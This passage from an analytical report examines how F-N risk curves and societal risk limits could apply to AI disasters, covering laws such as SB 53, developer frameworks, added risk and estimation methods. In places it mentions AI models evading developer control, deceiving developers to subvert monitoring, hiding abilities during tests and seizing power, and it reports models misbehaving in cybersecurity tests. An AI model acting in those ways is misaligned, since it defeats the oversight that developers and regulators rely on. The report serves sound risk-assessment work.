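When both alternatives give large accidents extra weight, their results depend heavily on the largest accident the analyst assumes, as the last column shows. The average for a hazard with a flat curve has the same weakness. If B's curve continues along the same line to 1 million deaths, expected disutility rises a thousandfold and Vrijling's measure about thirtyfold. The comparison with the limit line does not change, and a regulator who doubts the estimate for a million deaths can still use the comparison at 100 deaths.

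Vrijling's measure also fails the consistency test, because the standard deviations of independent activities do not add. Two independent activities like A would together have a measure of 4.5, which is less than twice the measure for one (6.3).

Jongejan doubts that one policy factor can capture what makes a risk acceptable. A poor man who drives an old, unsafe car to work hardly does so voluntarily, but he accepts the risk because he has no alternative. Jongejan would rather base the factor on the cost of the alternatives.

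### Limits for one site and for a whole country

Vrijling meant his limit to apply to an activity across the whole country. Most F-N lines apply to a single site, so the national risk they allow grows with the number of sites. If ten sites each lie exactly on F(N) = 0.01/N, their combined curve is F(N) = 0.1/N. An accident with 100 or more deaths is then expected once in 10,000 years at each site, but once in 1,000 years across the country.

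Vrijling's approach starts from the national limit and divides it. Suppose a country has n independent sites, each with only one possible accident, which kills N people and has a frequency of F. The variances add up, so the national standard deviation is N × √(nF). If the mean is small enough to ignore, the limit becomes 3N√(nF) ≤ 100β, or

F ≤ (100β/3)² / (n × N²).

This line has a slope of 2, and its height is inversely proportional to the number of sites. With 1,000 sites and a β of 0.03, it is the same as the Dutch line, 0.001/N². TU Delft points out this match, but its own β for factories is 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter.

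The derivation also holds only for sites with a single possible accident. A site whose curve followed the Dutch line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would just meet the limit, as would a site with one possible accident exactly on the line, but the first site's variance would be 13 times the second's.

The unit to which a regulator applies a limit can reverse the judgement of which option is acceptable. For roads that carry hazardous materials, the Dutch limit was 0.01/N² per kilometre. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On one, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the other, one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the rest have very little. Only the second route fails, although its total risk is about a fifth of the first's.

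If a regulator treats two plants as one activity, they share one limit. The owner could exploit this by splitting them into separate companies, each of which gets a full limit of its own. Dutch rules originally discouraged such splits, because each company then counted as a neighbour exposed to the other's accidents and had to meet the limit on individual risk. The government dropped that provision in 2004.

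Jongejan thinks a regulator would ideally divide a national limit among sites according to how much it costs to reduce risk at each one. Since those costs are hard to find out, he suggests using the amount of hazardous material instead, adjusted for how dangerous each substance is. In his example of six imaginary road routes, the busiest carries 36 percent of the adjusted total and gets 36 percent of the national limit of 1.5/N², or 0.54/N². He admits that the method lacks scientific rigour. Regulators would face the same problem in dividing a limit for AI among developers.

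British companies have to divide the limit for a single site among its possible accidents. Stanley and colleagues report that the companies usually make the target for each accident ten times stricter than the site limit, assuming that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar size, but describe this as a very generic rule that will often be inappropriate.

### Replies to the objection

Jongejan accepts that it may be impossible to formally link F-N lines to expected utility, but still considers the lines practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests. A regulator needs some limit, because one that is too strict wastes money and one that is too lenient allows too many disasters.

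Jongejan sees societal limits as a matter of efficiency and leaves fairness to the limits on individual risk. He therefore rejects the defense that the lines serve fairness and so do not need to rank activities by total harm. On his view, the line is defective because B meets it and A does not.

The defect may still be small compared with other errors. With a slope of 1 and accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, two curves that just meet the line can differ in expected deaths by a factor of at most 7.5, while estimates for rare industrial accidents can vary by orders of magnitude. If accidents could kill up to 8 billion people, the factor would rise to about 23.

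A regulator can also use the line to decide which activities need closer examination. Below the upper British line, the ALARP duty still applies, and the ALARP calculation uses expected deaths. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, removing all of B's risk for 30 years would be worth about £3.7 million, compared with £0.5 million for A. The operator of B would therefore have to consider much more expensive safety measures than the operator of A, even though B passed the test.

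This defence works only if failing the test leads to further study. Rheinberger and Treich describe a two-step procedure in which regulators first discard the options that fail the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Regulators following that procedure would discard A without learning that it was the safer activity. The former Dutch rule avoided this problem because authorities could still approve a plan above the line.

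## What AI developers report now and what a curve would have to count

The British and Dutch limits pair a number of deaths with a permitted frequency. Lawmakers and companies have also begun to specify numbers of deaths for AI disasters, but usually without a frequency.

### Harm thresholds in American and European rules

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single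 incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's figure of 50 is almost the same as HSE's, but HSE attached a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year to it. California's definition gives no frequency and says only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Its threshold also counts serious injuries, so it doesn't correspond exactly to a point on the N axis, which counts only deaths. An incident that killed 5 people and seriously injured 46 would exceed the threshold but appear on an F-N curve at N = 5.

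The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and the same wording about material contribution. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

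Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

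The law already allows a developer to put an F-N curve in these documents but does not require it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A careful estimate that later proved wrong would therefore probably not break the law.

European rules come closer to requiring a frequency. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that signatories must both model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

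### What companies publish

Safety standards usually define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from the international ISO/IEC Guide 51. Most AI companies have described only the severity.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each marked from 0 to 100 percent. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. One criterion was whether a company stated the maximum risk it would accept, expressed as a combination of severity and probability, and none of the twelve did. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each got 10 percent on this criterion, Meta for saying it hoped to encourage work on quantifying risks, and the other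 two for defining severe harm partly in numbers.

Companies did better at describing harm in words. On that criterion Meta scored 75 percent and xAI 50 percent, but Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Google DeepMind also declined to set any criteria for accepting risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

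| Source | Harm | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| British criterion | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
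| Former Dutch national line | 10 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They also graded only the frameworks, so a company would have got no credit for a probability it published elsewhere. Anthropic has since replaced the version they graded with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes regular risk reports.

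Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses its main claims in words rather than numbers. One of these is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on different kinds of evidence. To check how the four combine, a reader would need a number for each and an estimate of how much the evidence overlaps.

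Another claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Expected harm is an average, so it does not distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. On an F-N diagram, greater uncertainty might widen the band around the same curve, while greater risk would raise the curve. The system card's summary doesn't give a factor by which the risk might have grown. For biological weapons, Anthropic judged the model by capability thresholds.

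A company that wanted to replace these words with a curve could start with the probability that harm from a system will exceed some threshold within a set time, which is the kind of result Jackson and colleagues expect from risk models. That probability gives one point on the curve, and repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives the rest. The company would first have to decide what to count.

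### Model, developer or industry

A company's curve can look quite different depending on what it covers. Anthropic's September system card covers one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while only approved users can access Mythos 5.1 directly. The frequency of misuse probably differs between the two forms, so the model would need two curves. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing whole AI systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, for much the same reason.

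A curve for a developer would cover all its systems, as Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did for the categories of risk it considered. The August report also covers an unreleased model. It concludes that, for some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's own use is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than customers' use. A curve for only the products on sale would therefore leave out what the company considers the larger part of this risk. California collects summaries of internal risk, but the public could not rely on them for the missing information because they are exempt from the state's public records law.

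Only a curve for the whole industry would show how often society should expect an AI disaster of a given size. No developer can draw that curve alone, because it also depends on competitors' models. A regulator could add the developers' curves together, but Jackson and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare when groups model the same scenario differently.

The curves must also cover the same scenarios. F(N) is a sum over the accidents the analyst has thought of, so any other accident counts as zero. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded monitored two to four kinds of risk, and none had a process for finding new ones. Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously because it considered the research on them immature. A curve drawn on that basis could be lower than a competitor's simply because it covered fewer risks.

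### How long a yearly frequency stays true

A chemical plant may run much the same way for decades, so an estimate of its yearly accident frequency stays relevant for some time. Anthropic, by contrast, released version 5.1 of its most capable models on 1 September 2026 and version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

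Suppose a developer replaces its model every ten weeks. For the first model of the year, the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people is 1 in 10,000 a year, half the British limit of 2 in 10,000. The frequency then doubles with each of the next four models. The average over the five models is 6.2 in 10,000, about three times the limit, and the last model is at 16 in 10,000. A curve published in January that was correct for the first model would understate the year's average frequency by a factor of about six.

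The developer could make the numbers look even smaller by reporting the chance of an accident during each model's time on the market, which is about 1 in 52,000 for the first model. To compare this figure with a limit line, which is in events per year, the developer would have to convert it to a yearly frequency and include every model in use during the year.

Harm can also come after a developer withdraws a model. Someone might have copied the model, or used it to plan an attack that takes years to carry out. A curve for the coming year could therefore count either the disasters expected to happen that year, whichever model contributed, or the disasters that this year's models will eventually cause. The first count suits emergency planners, who need to know what may happen soon. The second is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because it includes harm that the release causes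 in later years.

### Total risk and added risk

A factory explosion usually has an obvious source. In a biological weapon attack, however, an AI model may have contributed, but so did the attackers, their suppliers and perhaps a weak public health system. There are at least three ways to count such an attack.

Suppose that attacks killing 1,000 or more people would happen 10 times every 10,000 years without AI and 15 times with it. In 12 of those 15 attacks, the attackers get material help from a model, but 7 of the 12 would have happened anyway.

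| What the analyst counts | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| All attacks, whether or not AI helped | 15 in 10,000 |
| Attacks to which AI materially contributed | 12 in 10,000 |
| Attacks that would not have happened without AI | 5 in 10,000 |

The wording of the California and New York laws is closest to the middle row. The laws exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. So a developer cannot exclude the risk from its model's answer just because a competitor's model would have given the same one. But New York's law lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

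Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses in their policies that let them judge their safeguards relative to those of competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That may be true for each company in turn, even if the companies together have greatly increased the risk.

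Added risk also becomes harder to measure as AI spreads. Measuring it means comparing the world as it is with a world without the model, and Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce. Even now, public databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI was involved.

A graph of added risk may not be an F-N curve, because it can rise as N increases, which an F-N curve can never do. Suppose AI raises the death toll of a certain attack from 10 to 100 but leaves its frequency at 0.01 a year. The added frequency is zero up to N = 10, because the attack already killed that many people, and 0.01 from N = 11 to N = 100. If AI also prevented some disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine development, the added frequency could be negative, which a logarithmic axis can't show.

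The best solution is probably to publish two ordinary F-N curves, one with the model and one without. Readers could then subtract one from the other, and the difference between the areas under the curves on linear axes would still equal the added expected fatalities. In the example, that is 90 × 0.01, or 0.9 deaths a year. A regulator would have to say whether its limit applies to total or added risk, because a developer could be above the limit on total risk but well below it on added risk.

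### One limit for five developers

Suppose a regulator sets a limit for the whole AI industry at F(N) = 0.01/N, the line through the British point. It divides the limit equally among five developers, so each gets 0.002/N. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, and each developer's share is 1 in 500,000.

The division works well if each developer's models can cause only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people, and the accidents are unrelated. If each developer is exactly at its limit, the five frequencies add up to 1 in 100,000, which is the industry's limit. This is the reverse of the argument about ten sites on one line.

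Now suppose all five models have the same flaw, perhaps because the developers trained them on overlapping data. If something triggers the flaw, all five fail in the same week and each failure kills 1,000 people. Each developer still reports an accident with 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 500,000 a year and meets its limit, but society faces a single disaster with 5,000 deaths at the same frequency.

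Whether this disaster exceeds the industry's limit depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, the limit for 5,000 deaths is 1 in 500,000, so the industry is still at its limit. With a slope of 2 and the same limit at 1,000 deaths, the limit for 5,000 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million, and the frequency of the disaster from the shared flaw is five times that.

The same calculation works for any number of developers. If k developers divide the limit C/N^a equally, each may have an accident with N deaths at a frequency of C/(k × N^a). A shared flaw turns these into one accident with k × N deaths at that frequency, while the limit for an accident of that size is C/(k × N)^a. Dividing the frequency by the limit gives

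k^(a − 1).

This is 1 for any number of developers when the slope is 1, and k when the slope is 2. If a regulator chose a steep line because it was especially concerned about large disasters, separate limits for each developer would fail to prevent those disasters.

The result for a slope of 1 is reassuring only if the failures kill no more people together than they would separately. Five failures at once might overwhelm hospitals that could cope with one, and one company's model might be the safeguard against another's. If the shared flaw killed 10,000 people instead of 5,000, the industry would be at twice its limit even with a slope of 1.

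An attack that uses several models can be counted more than once. Suppose one group of attackers needs help from all five models for an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the frequency of that attack is 1 in 500,000 a year. Under a rule of material contribution, every developer reports the whole attack. A regulator who adds up the reports gets 1 in 100,000 a year, five times the true frequency.

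If instead the attackers could use any one of the five models, each developer can correctly report that its own added risk is zero, because removing its model would leave the attackers with four others. The five reports would add up to zero even if the attack had a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the industry's limit.

| Case | Each developer reports, for 1,000 deaths | What the industry actually causes | Compared with the industry's limit of 0.01/N |
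|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated accidents | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000 | At the limit |
| Shared flaw | 1 in 500,000 | 5,000 deaths at 1 in 500,000 | At the limit |
| Attack that needs all five models, counted in full by each | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 deaths at 1 in 500,000 | One-fifth of the limit |
| Attack that needs any one model, counted as added risk | 0 | 1,000 deaths at 1 in 10,000 | Ten times the limit |

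The regulator could tell the developers to divide responsibility for a joint attack. For the attack that needs all five models, each could report 1,000 deaths at a fifth of the frequency, or 1 in 2.5 million a year. The five reports would then add up to the right curve. If each instead reported a fifth of the deaths at the full frequency, the regulator would see five reports of 200 deaths at 1 in 500,000 a year. Expected fatalities would be the same, but the chart would no longer show an attack with 1,000 deaths.

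The regulator cannot detect a shared flaw by combining five separate reports, because the reports would be the same whether or not the accidents were related. It would have to investigate what the models have in common and draw the industry's curve itself.

Equal shares are also only one option. Jongejan based the shares for road transport on the amount of hazardous material. The nearest equivalents for AI might be computing power or number of users, but neither measures danger well. Jackson and colleagues point out that harm also depends on who uses a model and how well potential targets can defend themselves. Under equal shares, if a sixth developer entered the market, the regulator would have to cut everyone's share by a sixth or let the total risk rise by a fifth. The regulator would also need a rule to stop a company from gaining extra shares by splitting up. SB 53 has a similar rule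 for its revenue test, which counts a developer together with its affiliates.

### Harm that a count of deaths leaves out

The horizontal axis of an F-N diagram starts at one death. If AI systems permanently took control of a government without killing anyone, the event would not appear on the diagram. The California and New York laws have a similar gap, because they count a model that evades human control as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or large property damage.

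The laws' reporting rules are somewhat broader. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This applies even if nobody was hurt. California will publish anonymised information about such reports each year from 2027, which could record warning signs that a curve of deaths would not show.

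Financial losses could go on a separate F-D curve. Combining them with deaths on one axis would require an exchange rate, and existing thresholds suggest quite different rates. If the casualty and damage limits in California's threshold are equally serious, one casualty is equivalent to about $20 million in damage. The same reasoning gives about $10 million per death for xAI's threshold and very roughly $100 million per casualty for OpenAI's. The lawmakers and companies probably did not intend these figures as valuations, but the rate chosen for a combined curve could greatly change where an economic disaster falls on the axis.

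Developers would also need to define a loss. New York's law excludes falls in the value of shares, so a stock market crash alone would not reach the $1 billion threshold. An economic collapse could kill people later through poverty or failing health services. British nuclear regulators count cancer deaths that occur decades after an accident, and AI developers would need a similar rule about how long after an event to keep counting.

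### Disasters that can happen only once

A yearly frequency is normally a long-run average, but human extinction can happen at most once, so it has no such average. Its frequency can only mean the rate at which it would occur in a given year if it had not already happened. At a constant rate of 0.01 a year, the probability of extinction within a century is 0.63, and so is the expected number of extinctions. For an ordinary accident, which can happen more than once, the expected number at the same rate is 1.

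A constant rate may itself be a poor assumption. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of AI killing everyone is 2 percent over the next ten years and negligible afterwards, because by then people will have either solved the problem or died. This averages about 1 in 500 a year over the decade but 1 in 5,000 a year over a century, so the same belief can appear on the chart at two heights a factor of ten apart.

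A developer could avoid this by plotting the probability that at least one event kills N or more people within a stated period, such as the next ten years. The developer could still show ordinary accidents on the same chart by using the formula 1 − exp(−Ft) to convert their yearly frequency F into a probability over t years. A regulator would have to convert its yearly limits the same way before comparing them with the curve.

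The horizontal axis should extend to the world's population, now a little over 8 billion, because a shorter axis would leave out the worst scenarios. The Hong Kong diagram for a waste plant ended at 10,000 deaths, and a developer that copied its axes would omit almost six more factors of ten.

A curve that extends past the world's population counts deaths that cannot happen. For a hazard with a slope of 0.5, ending the axis at 80 billion instead of 8 billion would roughly triple the estimate of expected fatalities. Every scenario in which nobody survives, whether it starts with a pathogen or with AI systems seizing power, belongs at the last point on the axis. The curve drops vertically there, and the height of the drop is the estimated frequency of human extinction. Near-extinction is too close to that point to distinguish by eye, so a developer would do better to print that frequency beside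 the chart as well.

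## How a developer could estimate the curve

An AI developer has almost no deaths to count, so it would have to build its F-N curve from a model of how disasters could happen, whereas a railway regulator can draw most of its curve from past crashes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide this work into building scenarios that trace the causal steps from a source of danger to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They found that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what a model can do, which is only an input to the calculation.

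### From a scenario to a frequency

The developer starts by listing scenarios that do not overlap. If one scenario is a criminal group using AI to attack hospitals and another is any attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer will count some disasters twice.

The developer first estimates how often each scenario starts. For a deliberate attack, this is the number of groups that might try, multiplied by the number of attempts each makes per year. The developer then estimates the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose four groups would each try to carry out a biological attack about once in four years, which makes one attempt a year. In each attempt, the group has a 20 percent chance of getting the material, then a 5 percent chance of producing a working weapon, then a 20 percent chance of releasing it before the police stop them. The frequency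 of completed attacks is 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.002 a year.

Multiplying the chances of the steps is correct only if each chance takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose an analyst of another three-step attack doesn't know whether the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers would have a 0.2 chance of completing each step and unskilled ones a 0.02 chance, and the two kinds are equally likely. The average chance per step is 0.11, and multiplying three of these gives 0.0013. The correct answer is the average of 0.2³ and 0.02³, which is 0.004, about three times as high. It is higher because attackers who get past the first step are probably skilled, so they are more likely to get past the second. Touzet and colleagues say published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such links.

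A completed attack might kill five people or a million, so each scenario also needs a distribution of deaths. If scenario 1 succeeds r₁ times a year and then has a chance p₁(N) of killing at least N people, and so on for the others, the curve is

F(N) = r₁ × p₁(N) + r₂ × p₂(N) + r₃ × p₃(N) + ...

### An example with three scenarios

A hypothetical developer considers three scenarios. In scenario A, an AI system that many hospitals use gives dangerous advice. Scenario B is the biological attack described above. In scenario C, the developer loses control of a model that then tries to seize power.

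| Scenario | Frequency per year | Chance of at least 10 deaths | At least 1,000 | At least 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each frequency by each chance and adding the results gives three points on the curve.

| N | From A | From B | From C | F(N) | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 | 0.0269 | 0.4% |
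| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00009 | 0.00029 | 31% |

The developer would expect a disaster with at least 10 deaths about once in 37 years, and one with at least 100,000 deaths about once in 3,400 years. Scenario A accounts for 93 percent of the frequency at 10 deaths and none of it at 100,000. If the developer made A half as frequent, the curve would fall by almost half at 10 deaths and would not change at 100,000.

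Since the curve never rises, it must lie between 0.00029 and 0.0021 from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. Adding up the lowest values the curve could take gives at least 31 expected deaths a year, most of them from the part of the curve above 1,000 deaths.

The developer can't set a similar upper limit on expected deaths without deciding the most people C could kill. If its worst outcomes killed exactly 100,000 people, they would add 9 expected deaths a year, and if they killed all 8 billion, they would add 720,000.

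### Mean and median curves

The developer is unlikely to know C's frequency to within a factor of ten. Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. Suppose the developer's median estimate for C is still 0.0001 a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.000001 to 0.01, a factor of 100 on either side.

In a bell curve, 90 percent of the area lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the standard deviation of the log frequency, σ, is 4.605/1.645, or 2.80. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). Here exp(σ²/2) is about 50, so C's mean frequency is about 0.005 per year, or once in 200 years, while its median is once in 10,000 years.

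The next table shows the whole curve for different values of C's frequency, with A and B unchanged.

| N | C at its 5th percentile | C at its median | C at its mean | C at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0268 | 0.0269 | 0.0318 | 0.0368 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0070 | 0.0120 |
| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00029 | 0.0047 | 0.0092 |

Using the mean instead of the median raises the first point by less than a fifth but the last one sixteenfold. If a regulator allowed disasters with 100,000 deaths once in 1,000 years, the developer would pass with its median curve and fail with its mean curve, although both come from the same beliefs. A report must therefore say which one it plots, because a company that wanted a low number would choose the median.

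The median doesn't reflect how high the frequencies in the upper half of the range are. The mean is the right figure for the expected number of disasters, but it can look exaggerated, because the developer believes there is a 92 percent chance that C's true frequency is lower. The mean also depends heavily on extreme values. Nearly two-thirds of C's mean comes from frequencies above once a decade, which have only a 0.7 percent chance under the distribution. If the developer ruled out those frequencies, the last point of the mean curve would fall from 0.0047 to 0.0019.

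The first and last columns of the table are the edges of a 90 percent band. The developer can shade this band around the curve, since a single line would look equally precise at both ends. The upper edge is 1.4 times the lower at 10 deaths and 46 times the lower at 100,000 deaths.

In practice every input is uncertain, so the developer needs a Monte Carlo simulation to calculate medians and the band. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the whole curve, and repeats this thousands of times. At each number of deaths, the band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated curves. The developer can add the scenarios' mean frequencies, but adding their medians or other percentiles can give the wrong total. Suppose there are ten independent scenarios, each as uncertain as C, and their medians add up to 0.001 a year. There is an even chance that at least one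 of the ten has a frequency above 0.0066, so the median of the total must be more than six times the sum of the medians.

### From test scores to probabilities

A developer knows a lot about what its models can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to turn that knowledge into probabilities in a risk scenario. The team, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, developed the method on cyberattacks and published the resulting models in a companion paper. They considered it suitable for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too, but had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

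The method defines a scenario by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, the suggested lists would give 560 combinations, so the method keeps only a small set that looks plausible, resembles past attacks and covers the main ways AI could help. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate these factors without AI, using incident reports and historical frequencies, and then estimate how much AI changes them. The results give the frequency and damage of successful attacks, which a developer would need to draw curves with and without its model.

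To estimate the change, Murray and colleagues take a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They pick a task and ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve it but nothing harder. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to complete a given step, such as writing a certain kind of malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. Analysts can then look up a new model's score and read off an estimate for each step. The benchmark stops being useful once leading models solve nearly all of it, because their scores are then too close to tell them apart.

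The developer puts the steps into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on those that lead to it. If an attacker must complete every step, the network multiplies the steps' chances of success. If any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, two independent ways into a computer system with success chances of 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. A Monte Carlo simulation then calculates how the experts' uncertainty affects the network's results. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with those of other experts.

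Applying the method to one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. The researchers therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. When it used each of two benchmarks of similar skills, its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

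Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The test involved one person and covered only estimates for attacks without AI, for which past attacks provide some guidance. Estimates of AI's effects are harder to check, but one of their models makes a testable prediction. It predicts that once AI models can solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench, certain criminal groups will each carry out substantially more ransomware attacks, enough for security firms to notice.

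The final result can take the form of a probability that yearly damage exceeds some amount. This looks like a point on an F-N curve but differs from one in three ways:

- The harm is in dollars, so the developer would need new estimates of deaths.
- The result covers a whole year's damage. A hundred attacks that cost $10 million each give the same total as one that costs $1 billion, while an F-N curve would separate them.
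- The simulation varies the experts' estimates of average damage and leaves out how much the damage differs from one attack to the next.

The third difference is the most serious for the tail. Suppose 99 percent of successful attacks kill 10 people and 1 percent kill 10,000. The average is about 110 deaths. An analyst who uses only the average, even with a range around it, will draw a curve that ends near 110 deaths. The correct curve extends to 10,000, because 1 in 100 successful attacks kills that many people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the distribution has a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

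They also wanted a single figure for total risk that decision-makers could compare with a limit. They gave this up because experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, which left too much of the risk uncovered. A developer using the method would still have to work out how much of the total risk its scenarios cover.

Errors in different scenarios may not cancel out. If a test underestimates what a model can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or the model hid its ability, the estimates for every scenario that uses the test will be too low.

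### Bands of deaths and likelihood

The second method covers many more scenarios but gives rougher numbers for each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It argues that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from poor performance at useful tasks. They then write a causal chain for each scenario and estimate the chance of each step.

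The results go into bands. There are six for severity, which can also measure money, jobs or environmental damage, but the versions for deaths are closest to an F-N diagram:

| Severity | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more |
| Tragic | 20 or more |
| Severe | 700 or more |
| Devastating | 40,000 or more |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more |

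The bands get wider as the death toll rises. A disaster that kills 50,000 people is in the same band as one that kills 3 million.

Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 to 1 in 1" down to "1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million". The lowest band covers chances below 1 in a trillion, so the table has no band for chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. Each likelihood applies to a period the assessors choose, such as one year or five years.

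A spreadsheet then combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Its main output, a report card, shows the highest level for each group of features and for the whole system, but doesn't add scenarios together. Suppose a system has ten separate scenarios that could each kill 40,000 people, with a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each. Each has risk level 5, so the report card shows 5, just as it would for a single scenario. The chance that at least one of the ten happens is about ten times the chance of a single scenario, which would be level 6.

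Two risks with the same level can also differ greatly in expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths both have level 7, but the expected number of deaths is 70 in the first case and 3,500 in the second. If level 7 were used as a limit, the line between those two points would have a slope of about 0.54. This is much flatter than the British slope of 1, and so more lenient towards large disasters.

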